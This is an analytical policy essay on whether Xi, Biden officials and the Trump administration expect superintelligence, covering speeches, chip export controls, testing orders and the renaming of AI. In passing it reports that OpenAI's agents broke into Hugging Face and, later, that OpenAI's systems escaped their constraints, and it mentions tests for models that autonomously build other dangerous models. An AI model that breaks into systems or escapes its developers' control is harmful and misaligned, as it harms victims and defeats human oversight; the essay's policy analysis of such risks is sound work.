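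Trivium China concluded from that speech that Xi had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That conclusion relies heavily on the phrase "increasingly evident". The image of a double-edged sword covers benefits as well as dangers, and Xi could have meant that both were becoming easier to see. In the same speech, he put AI first among the frontier fields in which he wanted major national projects.

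Most of the safety passage in Shanghai was therefore familiar. The monitoring system dated from April 2025 at the latest and human control from 2021, while the classification of risks came from a technical framework. The new part was the public warning by China's top leader, before a foreign audience, that people could lose control of AI.

### Why he said it

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, attributes the change to the progress of Chinese AI. When Chinese models lagged, she argues, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought rules for particular applications were enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she says, leaders have moved safety from the end of their speeches to a more prominent place. Consistent with her argument, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which alarmed policymakers in Washington,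 just as the conference opened.

Lu's explanation accounts for Xi's own attention to the subject better than the government's. The Third Plenum made its promise and the standards committee described power-seeking AI in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 had persuaded the world that Chinese models were competitive. Writing about distant dangers is part of a technical committee's job, but a president has to choose among many subjects and may wait until one seems urgent.

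American models could also have made it urgent. Paul Triolo, writing for Asia Society, notes that Anthropic's Mythos had intensified the debate about how to restrict the release of powerful models. A Chinese leader might fear an American system that escapes its developers, however advanced China's own AI is. The best-known example is the attack that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but it can't explain the speech because the agents' role became known only after Xi had spoken.

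Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". China wants to lead international AI governance, and she points out that it needs to engage with other countries' concerns to do so credibly. In 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on binding limits. Xi's warnings about loss of control make him sound as if he shares the signatories' concerns.

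There is plenty of evidence that the speech as a whole was diplomacy. The day before, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed. No major Western democracy joined. Johanna Costigan, in the same DigiChina forum, thinks Beijing was addressing the many countries without a leading AI laboratory. Directly after the sentence on human control, Xi objects to governments that stretch the idea of national security in AI, an apparent complaint about American restrictions. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University explained the speech in *Beijing Review*, a magazine for foreign readers. He emphasised open-source technology and named data security, cyber risks and unequal development as the problems to manage.

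Diplomacy explains the warning about loss of control less well. Xi had given the Politburo a similar warning in January, which Xinhua left out of its summary. If the warning had been meant only for foreigners, there would have been little reason to give it in a closed meeting and then withhold it for months. It is also an odd way to attract developing countries. Alvin Wang Graylin wrote for Asia Society that governments at a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva that month gave priority to building capacity, while most non-governmental groups ranked safety first.

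Western scientists were more receptive. Triolo heard a leading safety researcher joke in Shanghai that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Xi may have wanted that reaction and still meant what he said. He also raised human control with Trump that year. The January speech is the best available evidence that he was sincere, although it was about technology in general.

Arcesati instead asks what Xi wants to control. In Chinese policy, "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that honestly answers a student's question about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square does what its user wants, but the Party would consider it out of control. A government could spend a great deal on preventing such answers without learning anything about how to restrain a superintelligence.

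She accepts that *shikong* (失控) in this speech probably means AI systems that misbehave, but she finds no clear sign that the leadership is concerned about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Citing an essay in *Qiushi* from the day before the speech, she suggests that the Party may be leaning towards a wider idea of human control, which includes people's judgment and power over their own lives.

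### The theory journal's essay as a test

Arcesati doesn't name the essay, but one that *Qiushi* dates to 15 July fits her description. It is titled 让技术永远成为人的工具 ("Let technology forever be a tool of humans") and appeared under the pen name Wen Ping. If the leadership had begun to worry about misaligned AI, the journal that explains its thinking to officials would be a natural place to raise the subject, and the essay might describe systems that deceive their developers or resist being switched off.

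Wen also warns that people may stop judging for themselves and accept whatever answer an algorithm gives, and that workers may end up labelling data for machines. In the most serious case Wen describes, AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, while ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge its decisions. Wen blames a belief that algorithms can do everything, and traces it to Western thinking since the Industrial Revolution. The essay cites Marx's view of machines as extensions of human ability, and Zhuangzi's story of Cook Ding, whose skill in carving an ox goes beyond the use of his knife.

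In line with this diagnosis, Wen recommends laws on data and algorithms, ethics reviews from research to deployment, accountability for companies, and better public understanding of AI. Wen lists "model evaluation" among the stages that need clear rules but does not mention testing whether a model obeys its developers.

Wen writes in the essay that AI remains in essence materialised labour and an extension of human intellect, however complex a model or vast a computing cluster becomes. This claim is harder to reconcile with a belief in superintelligence. If it were true by definition, no system could ever have aims of its own, and the problem of alignment would hardly arise.

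This supports Arcesati's broad reading of human control, but the essay is weaker evidence than its date suggests. Wen never uses the word *shikong*, and is commenting on Xi's speech of 8 July, which didn't use it either. The essay shows how *Qiushi* explained the "double-edged sword", but doesn't settle what Xi meant by loss of control nine days later. Its broad idea of control still matters, because a country that handed more and more decisions to software could lose the ability to take them back even if no machine disobeyed an order.

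The articles that followed the speech are more relevant, but they disagree with one another. On 22 July, People's Daily (2026) asked Zhu Konglin, an academic, about thinking machines. He said that AI was becoming a decision-making machine whose outputs people can't fully predict. He considered what would happen when machines could think as well as humans "or even better" (甚至超过), and said that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. Two days later, Wang Meihua wrote in the paper's overseas edition about students who let AI write their essays. Wang was sure that AI can rearrange what is known but can't create something from nothing.

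Zhu's view implies that AI may one day exceed human thought, while Wang's implies that it can't do so in the way that matters most. Party newspapers usually repeat an agreed line where one exists, so two such different views within three days suggest there was none on superintelligence. Both writers are mainly concerned with what people will lose. Zhu worries about human warmth, moral judgment and creativity, and Wang about the effort of thinking for oneself.

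### Rules, testing and institutions

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Scott Singer had likewise predicted regulation soon after the April 2025 session. Before Xi spoke, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 had committed the state to better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision for AI, but it sets no test that a powerful model has to pass.

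Around the time of the conference, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner, issued an action plan on cooperation in AI development. It also issued an initiative with the Cyberspace Administration on governing AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Costigan cites passages from the two documents about helping the Global South and respecting different models of government. In smaller meetings, experts discussed more practical forms of control. Samm Sacks of New America heard them ask whether agents should have legal liability and whether every humanoid robot should carry an identity number so that officials could monitor it from the factory to the end of its life.

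Asia Society contributors differ on how seriously China was taking loss of control that summer. Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and describes a growing network of institutions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, which evaluates models on hundreds of benchmarks, and the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a plan to test models and agents throughout their development. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has created ForesightSafety Bench, which covers autonomous agents as well as catastrophic and existential risks.

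Graylin attended the same conference and gave a much less hopeful account. Chinese laboratories told him that they generally treat safety as following government rules. People close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information, and he concludes that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win support in Beijing. He found more room for cooperation against criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

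Triolo writes mostly about researchers who build tests, while Graylin focuses on the companies whose models would be tested and the officials who could require it. Graylin's account is the better guide to present rules, because a test changes little if a developer can ignore the result. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has legal authority to examine a private company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors.

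Both men were writing in the summer of 2026, soon after the speech, and a leader's words can take much longer to become policy. Xi's 2019 remarks on blockchain took 20 months to appear in a published policy. At that pace, rules citing his Shanghai speech would appear in early 2028. So if no new rules appeared by December 2026, that would be little evidence of whether he meant the warning. The possible export limits on advanced models might come sooner, but they wouldn't necessarily be about safety.

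Xi's three speeches of 2026 show more concern about AI than the April 2025 readout, but by the four tests of engagement they don't show much more engagement with superintelligence. He doesn't name it in any of them, so he still fails the test of mention, although the term was in use in China. A report that Fudan University scholars prepared for the same Shanghai conference had "the age of superintelligence" (超级智能时代) in its title.

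Xi comes closer to showing that he understands the idea of superintelligence, because he refers to a machine that thinks and a technology that escapes control, and both are more than ordinary software. But he also places AI in a line with steam and electricity, and everything he says could apply to AI that doesn't surpass people. Even a fairly unintelligent program could get out of control by spreading through a power grid. As for whether he expects superintelligence, he says that AI is advancing at a staggering speed but gives no date or likelihood for anything beyond today's systems.

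The result of the action test is the most likely to change. Monitoring and emergency response still make as much sense for ordinary software as they did in 2025. A rule requiring companies to stop training any model that had tried to escape its developers would be much stronger evidence, and the 2024 framework shows that Chinese officials already know what such a rule would have to prevent.

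## Biden administration officials who expected AGI

Xi has given no public date for AI that matches human ability, but Ben Buchanan has. Buchanan was President Joe Biden's special adviser on AI until January 2025. In March 2025 he appeared on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. According to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, he thought AGI might be only a few years away and would probably arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he thinks transformative AI is likely before the end of the decade.

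The dates are compatible, but transformative AI by 2030 is a bolder forecast than AGI by 2030, because a country could have AGI for years before its hospitals and factories changed much. Klein's definition of AGI is also demanding. The description of the New York Times episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* defines it as a system that can "beat humans at almost any cognitive task", which is more than matching them.

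Klein wanted Buchanan on the show partly because he had no connection to an AI lab. Buchanan had no AI products to sell, unlike Eddie Wu of Alibaba, but he did have a record to defend, since American limits on chip sales to China look wiser if AGI is near. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the AI critic Gary Marcus agreed that AGI will matter a great deal when it comes, but thought Klein was far too certain that it was imminent. The episode's title also claims too much, because it presents one adviser's forecast as something the government knows.

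### What they said in office

Three months earlier, Buchanan had avoided the subject. CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) is a transcript of his public conversation with Gregory Allen on 9 December, when he had 42 days left in the White House. Allen praised the administration for "wrestling openly with what might come of things like AGI". Buchanan replied by describing general-purpose systems, "without getting into the AGI discussion", which he said were valuable to national security even if they weren't general intelligence. He may already have held the view he later gave Klein, but he didn't express it in this conversation.

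Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had been more forthcoming in October. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) told an audience of officers that experts disagreed about what would come next. Some expected AI's capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", perhaps well within the decade. Others thought progress had plateaued or soon would, so applying existing AI would matter most. The first view is close to recursive self-improvement, and the second resembles the outlook that ChinaTalk's Skeptic attributes to Beijing. Sullivan said the government had to prepare for the whole range, but he didn't say which end he thought more likely.

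He sounded more alarmed in his last days in office. At a White House briefing on 13 January 2025, reporters asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. He named the speed at which AI would transform the world, not China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). A few days later he phoned two journalists with a warning, which they published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

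In that article, the phrase "potentially God-like powers" and the description of a technology that many believe will be smarter than humans are the journalists' words, not Sullivan's. They quote Sullivan warning about lethal weapons spreading to more people, lost jobs and misinformation, and saying, "I personally am not an AI doomer." AI that is less capable than people in most respects could cause all three harms. For example, a program that knows only biology might help somebody make a weapon. Sullivan's quoted words show that he thought the matter was urgent, but not that he expected AGI.

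### The October 2024 memorandum

On the day of Sullivan's October speech, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its public text doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It refers to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose systems near the best current performance. Its drafters almost certainly knew the other terms, since a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI the following month. They may have thought AGI too vague for a directive that two dozen officials had to carry out.

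The memorandum attributes recent AI progress to four causes: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger sets of training data. It says these causes "show little sign of abating", so AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". This forecast gives no date or upper limit, and is compatible with either superintelligence in 2030 or decades of steady improvement in office software.

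Most of the orders concern ordinary competition. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, Brainard (2024) called keeping the lead in the most advanced models vital to security. Biden accordingly told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists, help companies get permits for data centres and power lines, and protect American developers from foreign spies. He also told the military and intelligence services to use more AI. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), officials said the purpose was to keep an edge over rivals while building safeguards for the government's use of AI.

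The orders on testing come closest to AGI. Biden directed the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether it could carry out malicious acts autonomously, and whether it could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". The last would be a dangerous form of recursive self-improvement. A tester might give a model computing power and see whether it could, without help, train a second model to break into networks and then deploy it.

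The request for that test suggests that the government expected more than better chatbots. But the memorandum doesn't give anyone the power to act on a bad result. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm public safety, it would inform the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the developer could still release the model. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which covers such matters as countering adversaries' use of AI, so the American public record is also incomplete.

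### Why slow a rival's chips

The Biden administration's most forceful AI policy came two years before the memorandum. On 7 October 2022, the administration stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The rules also covered many chips made abroad, because their makers depend on American technology. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes the aim as freezing China's advanced chip production and supercomputing.

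The United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. Three weeks before the rules appeared, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, Kevin Wolf called the speech a "transformational document".

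A belief in AGI could justify the chip controls even though American companies lose sales. China couldn't make equally good chips, so the controls should delay its developers. The value of that delay depends on how much of an advantage comes from building AGI first. If an American system could do AI research ten times as fast as today's researchers, and China built its equal a year later, the Americans would by then have done ten years' worth of research. If that lead kept growing, a year's delay could easily be worth more than all the lost chip sales. In an industry where rivals copy each other's products, a year's lead brings perhaps a year of extra profit, and giving up a large market to get it is much harder to justify.

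The need for chips and experiments would slow such a system down, but the argument's bigger weakness is its assumption that the lead would last. Axios wrote, in a passage that doesn't quote Sullivan, that neither country would win outright, because others would soon match any advance through their own research or by hacking and spying. It cited how quickly Russia matched the American atomic bomb. If Axios is right, the controls can extend the American lead for a while but can't make it permanent.

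Sullivan explained these conditions more clearly after he left office. He and Tal Feldman, who had worked on AI in the same administration, published an article with eight scenarios for competition with China. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the US*, the interviewer asked about the scenario in which AI leads to AGI, a country that falls behind struggles to catch up, and China is racing to get there. Sullivan described a world that would soon reach "true superintelligence", with AI that improves itself. The case for denying China chips is strongest in that world. If AI reached a plateau instead, the controls would still hold back Chinese weapons designers, but the lost sales would matter more.

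The record is less clear on whether officials reasoned this way in 2022. Sullivan didn't mention AGI in his speech that September. He grouped AI with microelectronics and quantum computing, and treated biotechnology and clean energy as equally important. The reasons he gave were scientific discovery, economic growth and military modernisation. When Buchanan defended the administration's record in December 2024, he pointed out that the chip controls came before ChatGPT. The timing shows that officials took AI seriously early, but not that they expected AGI.

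Senior Biden officials told Axios anonymously that every move was meant to keep China from winning in AI. Buchanan likewise said publicly in December that one priority was "making sure the Chinese don't build this technology on their own". Both remarks fit a race to AGI, but they don't show that the officials expected it, since governments have also fought hard to stay ahead in jet engines. Sullivan has since also made a purely commercial argument, which doesn't depend on AGI being possible. He told the journalist Tina Nguyen that companies selling to China would get more orders in the short term but help build a competitor that would later squeeze them.

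### How ready the government was

Klein argued to Buchanan that if AGI was only a few years away, the government should have had plans for workers who might lose their jobs and for its own operations, yet it seemed to have few. But the Marketing AI Institute concluded from the same conversation that the government was actively preparing for AGI. The memorandum supports Klein's criticism on jobs and gives some support to the Institute's conclusion on security.

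In the memorandum, Biden asked for two economic studies, one of the market for people with AI skills and one of the American AI industry's competitive strengths. Neither would have helped him decide what to do if software took over most of the work of accountants or paralegals. His October 2023 executive order on AI was broader. Buchanan said in December that it dealt with AI's effects "from healthcare to hiring to housing" and that agencies had finished all of its tasks on time. But rules on how employers use AI to choose among applicants would do little for workers if those employers stopped hiring.

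Sullivan listed "massive disruption and dislocation of jobs" among the dangers when he spoke to Axios. He also said the government would need a new kind of relationship with AI companies because they would hold so much power. After four years as national security adviser, he didn't know whether regulation and some official support would be enough or whether something more ambitious was needed, and he said some of the smartest people he knew were still working on that question.

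The officials' best defence is one they gave while still in office. Sullivan argued that nobody knew how fast AI would advance, so policy had to work in very different futures. Buchanan favoured standards and tests over regulation. He compared AI to the early railways, where trains ran faster once companies and the government had agreed on safety standards. This is a reasonable case for testing models before deciding what to restrict, but it doesn't explain the lack of plans for workers. A government could draft emergency unemployment benefits for a sudden loss of office jobs, and if AI stalled, it would have wasted only some officials' time.

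AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes nearly the opposite criticism, that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm AI already does. This doesn't fit the memorandum well, because its drafters wrote at length about privacy, discrimination and errors in systems that agencies already used, and they limited the safety tests to "current and near-future" models. A fairer criticism is that Biden's officials planned too little for the future that some of them expected.

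They also started late. Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before he left office. The military and intelligence agencies had 30 days to set up a group on buying AI, and their chief AI officers had 45 days to form another, but many of the more important deadlines came after Trump took office. The 90-day tasks, such as the review of intelligence priorities, were due two days after his inauguration, and the tests of two frontier models were due in late April 2025.

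Buchanan expected "far more continuity than not" from the new administration, although Trump's party had promised to repeal the executive order. Trump revoked it, and Nguyen says he rolled back all of it. The memorandum was a separate directive, so it didn't lapse automatically, but Biden had issued it to carry out the order and it relied on the order's definitions. The chip controls lasted longer, but the US government later loosened them by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China.

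### What became public only afterwards

These officials did better on the four tests of engagement after leaving office than before. In October 2024 Sullivan showed understanding by distinguishing AI that builds on itself from ordinary progress, though he didn't use the word superintelligence. He gave no odds, so he didn't meet the test of expectation. The clearest evidence of action is the order to test whether models could build other dangerous models. The chip controls, the administration's 2024 talks with China on AI risk, and the two countries' understanding on nuclear weapons are weaker evidence because they also had ordinary motives.

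Buchanan gave his forecast of AGI in March 2025. That August, Sullivan listed "existential" risks as one of four categories of AI's effects in an interview that 80,000 Hours later rebroadcast, and he named superintelligence in the PBS interview. Both men may have already held these views in office, where officials have to keep to agreed language. A White House adviser who predicted AGI by 2029 would also have faced questions about jobs that the administration couldn't answer.

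Buchanan's case also suggests that Beijing's silence on AGI is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe. Even in Washington, he declined to discuss AGI publicly six weeks before leaving government. A Chinese official with the same opinion would be unlikely to explain it on a podcast after retiring.

But Buchanan was an adviser, so comparing him directly with Xi would be misleading. Biden's own view is much harder to find. In October 2024, Sullivan quoted one of the president's favourite lines, that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty, but someone could believe that without expecting AGI.

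## The Trump administration's changing view of superintelligence

Several of Donald Trump's advisers have talked about AGI while in office, whereas Biden's mostly waited until they had left government. At first, Trump's advisers mainly said that AGI wasn't coming soon. The administration has no single view, because these advisers have disagreed with one another and sometimes with the president.

### 2025: dominance without AGI

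Three days into his second term, Trump signed an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, its aims are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order uses the ordinary legal definition of AI, and very good software could serve all three aims without being superintelligent.

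Vice President JD Vance presented this approach to foreign governments at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The summit was the third in a series that had begun with a focus on AI safety, and Vance told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also promised that AI would never replace human beings. Taken literally, this predicts that AGI, which could replace many people, will not be built, but politicians have good reason to reassure workers whatever they privately expect.

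Three months later Vance sounded less certain. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the AI 2027 scenario. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. He gave no date or odds for superintelligence, but he took the question seriously and saw the main obstacle to a pause, which is better evidence that he understood the issue than anything in his Paris speech.

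David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's first AI "czar", rejected the scenario's main premise. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" were wrong. Those narratives, he said, assumed a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals far behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. He argued that the best models from several companies were instead performing at about the same level. Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

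Sacks had a point about take-off, since a company whose model had begun to improve itself rapidly should have been pulling ahead. But several companies could also approach AGI side by side. Krishnan's claim was too strong, because one product release can't prove much about the next three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* reported that by September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to use their most advanced models to train the next generation.

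Sacks and Krishnan distinguished superintelligence from ordinary AI and said how close they thought AGI was, so they meet the tests for understanding and expectation, even if they were wrong.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was closer to their view than to the scenario Vance had read. It describes a race for global dominance, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Its measures include faster permits for data centres, support for open models and exports of American AI to allies. The plan doesn't use the terms AGI or superintelligence. It does call for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, which would be useful against a superintelligence, but its stated reason is that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

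The administration also tried to remove existing rules. In December 2025 Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". These steps fit the view of officials who thought AI would remain a tool.

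### Selling chips to a rival

Chip policy is a better guide to officials' beliefs than their talk of a race, because it forced them to choose between keeping a lead and making money. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's export controls. It reversed that decision in July, and the following month Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for a 25 per cent share, but not of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. After that announcement, Chinese officials turned out to be wary of the H200.

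These sales are hard to reconcile with a belief that the US and China are in a decisive race to superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American laboratories have a million H200s and Chinese laboratories have 100,000. Nvidia then sells the Chinese laboratories 300,000 more at $30,000 each. The US government gets $2.25 billion of the $9 billion in revenue, and the American advantage falls from 10:1 to 2.5:1. If Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, some American laboratories will also have to wait for theirs. An official who thought this advantage would determine which country controlled a superintelligence would be unlikely to sell most of it for $2.25 billion, but one who saw AI as a large and growing export industry might welcome the deal.

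Trump's officials defended the sales in commercial terms. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese companies that write their software for Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch to a Chinese supplier. That dependence could help the United States in a competition that lasts 15 years, but it would matter little if superintelligence arrived in three. Krishnan described winning the AI race as a matter of market share, which helps explain the policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with Beijing.

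Someone who believed the race would be decisive might still think it safe to sell older chips if the best ones stayed in the United States. That argument is fairly strong for the H20 but weaker for the H200, which laboratories can use to train advanced models. The sales don't show what every official believed, because the president made the final decision. But the sales fit the forecasts of Sacks and Krishnan, who expected no sudden take-off, much better than they fit the scenario Vance had read.

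Trump remained close to Nvidia even after its dealings with China became a scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive on 12 November, after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a data-centre company accused of helping China get restricted chips. The board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Trump may simply have trusted an adviser he liked, but he did not act as though access to chips would decide a race to superintelligence.

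### Mythos, rogue agents and the argument over safeguards

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Officials who disagreed about AGI could now more easily agree that some AI was dangerous, because a model that can find a way into a bank's payment system is a threat even if no one ever builds AGI.

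The White House drafted an order on such models, but Trump rejected it a few hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns (BGR, a lobbying firm, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Sacks had stepped down as czar by then but still advised the president. Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (quoted in binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Twelve days later he privately signed a weaker version, which reduced the access requested from companies to advanced models before their release from 90 days to about a month (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

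Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends government networks, uses classified tests to decide which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. If the model found a flaw in software that rural hospitals use, for example, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury would check the flaw and coordinate the repair, ideally before criminals had a similar model.

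Every step for developers is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system. The order is also narrower than Biden's 2024 memorandum, which directed testers to check whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models, the ability most relevant to superintelligence. Trump's order asks the NSA to test only for hacking ability, so a model that could do most of an AI researcher's job but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

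AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes the July attack on Hugging Face as the first in a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints. The June order did little to address AI systems that act without instructions. Its section on crime directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, which assumes that a person is using the AI as a tool. If a company's agents break in on their own during a test, it isn't clear whom prosecutors should charge.

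By mid-September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The incidents came after the June order, so they can't explain it, but they probably explain some of this later activity. Politics may also explain some of it, because voters were pressing lawmakers to slow AI down and the midterm elections were approaching.

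Bessent became the administration's main advocate of AI safeguards. The Los Angeles Times reports that he favoured modest, voluntary guardrails, and that this approach shaped policy over those months while other officials disagreed about whether to regulate AI at all. He also wanted the United States and China to notify each other about AI incidents. Safeguards matter to the Treasury because much of the financial system depends on software that models like Mythos could attack. Bessent didn't argue for them in terms of superintelligence, and his case doesn't require believing in it.

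Another draft order would have gone further by creating a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models. Wall Street has a similar body, through which the industry writes and enforces rules for brokers under a government agency's supervision. The administration circulated the draft internally, but the order stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* relied on two people who had seen the draft.

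### A new name for AI

Trump's choice of "super intelligence" looks more like a branding exercise than a judgment about what machines can do. On Saturday 19 September he told his social media followers that people considered "artificial intelligence" inaccurate and "ineloquent", and asked them to vote on alternatives. The next day he dropped "Supreme Intelligence", which he said was losing badly because of its association with the Supreme Court. He then asked them to choose between "Superior Intelligence" and "Extreme Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns*. Two days later, at the United Nations, he announced "super intelligence" instead.

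Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that researchers had used the term "superintelligence" for years. Trump didn't use it in their sense. He told the UN that the new name "sounds much better" and was more accurate. According to MeriTalk, he explained a week later, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful." He objected to the word "artificial", which he takes to mean fake. He didn't say that the technology surpassed people, and a real superintelligence would still be artificial.

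The order that made the new name official comes no closer to the researchers' meaning. According to the text that Hindustan Times reproduces, today's most advanced systems "increasingly amplify human ingenuity" and empower Americans to do things that used to be impossible. This wording describes the systems as useful tools, whereas governments would worry about a superintelligence because it might not need human ingenuity at all.

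Agencies have treated the change as one of vocabulary. In October the Marine Corps told its personnel that SI covers the same technologies as AI and that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use stay the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Pentagon renamed its AI office on 13 November and gave it a new logo, but its existing programmes continued uninterrupted, which suggests that the department does not think it has acquired machines smarter than people.

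Renaming AI may also have made superintelligence harder for officials to discuss. In November the US government's broadcaster, VOA, published a story about "SI (commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI)". The story began with military software and went on to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubted that people could stay in control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than they are. VOA presented this as a concern about SI, so a reader could easily think Wang meant the software that armies already use. Officials who want to distinguish the two can't easily return to the old term. In October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

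Trump has used the term "super intelligence", but that doesn't show that he understands the idea. His remarks on AI's dangers are more informative. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' as leaders jostle over dangers*, in The Straits Times, reports that he told the UN that the people who predicted death from global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". He had clearly heard the claim that AI could cause human extinction, but he dismissed it because of who was making it, without saying why such a machine was impossible or how people would control it.

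He also told the UN that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. Trump was using his new name for all AI, and he had spent the previous year loosening limits on chip sales to China, so the remark is weak evidence that he believed in a decisive race. His forecast that week was that AI might come to as much as 25 per cent of US GDP, which would be an extraordinary boom but wouldn't require machines that outthink people.

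### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed the renaming order and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed the Accord. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with internal and external auditors to assess the safety of the companies' models. The Accord left open the possibility of later regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", but companies would not be fined for ignoring it.

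The Accord was still a change for an administration that had opposed most rules on AI. In Paris, Vance had treated safety concerns as an obstacle, and 19 months later Trump was asking companies to hire safety auditors. Bessent's preference for voluntary measures had prevailed over the view that the government needed no safeguards of its own. The companies could accept the Accord easily enough because they would choose and pay the auditors themselves.

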